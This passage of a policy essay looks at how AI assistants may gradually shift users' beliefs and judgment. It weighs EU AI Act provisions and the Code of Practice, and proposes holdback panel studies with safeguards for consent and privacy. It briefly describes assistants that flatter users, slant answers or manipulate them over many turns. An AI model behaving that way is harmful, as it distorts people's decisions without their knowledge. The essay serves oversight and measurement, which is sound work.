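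The ban can cover slow harm. The law's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time" and adds that the company need not have intended significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines also require a causal link, and the ban applies both to companies that provide AI systems and to organisations that use them.

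Most drift would still be hard to fit into the ban's terms. An assistant that agrees too readily may not count as purposefully manipulative, and growing overconfidence about loans may never lead to one identifiable harmful decision. Someone would also have to show that people decided differently because of the assistant, which is the same causal question that a study of drift faces. The ban also doesn't require anyone to look for the harms it makes illegal.

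The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gets closer to monitoring. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to providers of the most advanced models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

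The code defines this risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It specifically mentions influence that people can't reasonably detect over "multi-turn interactions". But those interactions can each be a single conversation, and the definition doesn't mention effects that build up over months. An accidental slant also may not count as "strategic". Companies must also look for other risks to society, including risks to public mental health and democratic processes, and drift could count as one of these.

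After release, companies that follow the code must gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a company could study what its model can do without measuring its effect on people. The code's eleven examples of monitoring methods include collecting user feedback, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and supporting outside research on a model's effects. Another part of the code suggests surveys of how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. A panel with a holdback group would fit these provisions well, but the code doesn't require one. A company could instead rely mainly on user feedback, which tends to miss people who have adopted a false belief.

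The EU began enforcing much of this only recently. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and the ban on manipulation on that date. Rules for certain high-risk AI systems will apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

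### Consent

People who join a panel agree to be studied for effects that nobody fully understands, some of which they may be unable to notice. The AI Act's definition of informed consent for real-world trials of AI systems is a sensible standard. Under it, people must agree freely and specifically, after learning about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision.

If the company tells Ana that it is watching for overconfidence, she may check her work more carefully, and the study will underestimate drift among ordinary users. The company can reduce this effect by telling members what it measures but waiting until afterwards to tell them which version they had and which topics it suspected of a slant. Since both halves of the panel know the same amount, the comparison between them should remain fair, though it may understate how much people outside the panel are changing.

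Consent is harder to obtain at work. If the bank asks Ana to join, she may not feel able to refuse, and she could reasonably fear that a low score would keep her from being promoted. The bank shouldn't know who has joined or see any individual's results. It could still receive an average for all its loan officers if there were enough of them.

### Surveillance

Records of how people's beliefs and abilities change over two years are sensitive. A company could use them to find out who is easiest to persuade, and an employer or government might demand copies. Mitchell and colleagues raise privacy and surveillance as drawbacks of any long controlled study.

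Most of the danger comes from collecting more data than the study needs. The panel can work with test scores and a few usage figures, without the text of any conversation. A few thousand volunteers are enough, so there is no reason to score every user's psychology from their messages. An outside team can store the scores separately from people's names, delete them on a fixed date, and refuse to let anyone use them for advertising or personalisation.

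Some risk would remain even so, but having no panel also carries risks. Companies already keep records of conversations and can learn a lot from them about what users believe. Without a panel, users would not learn whether their own judgment has changed.

### Withholding a better product

People in the holdback group may spend months with an assistant that makes more mistakes. If the new version gives better medical advice, some of them could be harmed by not having it.

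Nobody knows at release, though, whether the new version is better for users' judgment, and a company that gives it to everyone at once may never find out. A holdback of 2,600 people is also tiny for a product with 100 million users, fewer than three in every 100,000. Its small size doesn't make the loss acceptable to the people held back, so the company should tell them beforehand, pay them and let them switch whenever they want, while continuing to test those who switch.

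Both groups should get security fixes and corrections to dangerous advice immediately. The company should also set a rule for stopping the experiment early if either group is clearly doing worse. Holding back only one feature of the latest model, such as memory, further weakens the objection, because nobody has to use an outdated assistant.

### Companies that measure themselves

A developer has a reason to avoid finding drift, because drift is a fault in its own product. It might choose easy tests, set the alarm threshold too high or stop the study after a bad quarter. A company worried about the legal ban on manipulation may also prefer not to run a holdback study, because such a study is some of the best evidence that an assistant caused people to decide differently.

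Publishing the tests, the limit and the planned response before the release would make it harder to change them later. An outside team could hold the scores and run the alarm, with a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

The code of practice sets a useful precedent by requiring companies to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can use this access to check whether an assistant flatters people or slants its answers. To measure drift, they would also need the company to assign versions to users at random and put evaluators in touch with users who agree to take part.

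A regulator could ask a company for the results of a panel only if the company has set one up. The baseline can't be measured after release, so any requirement to set up a panel would have to apply before then.
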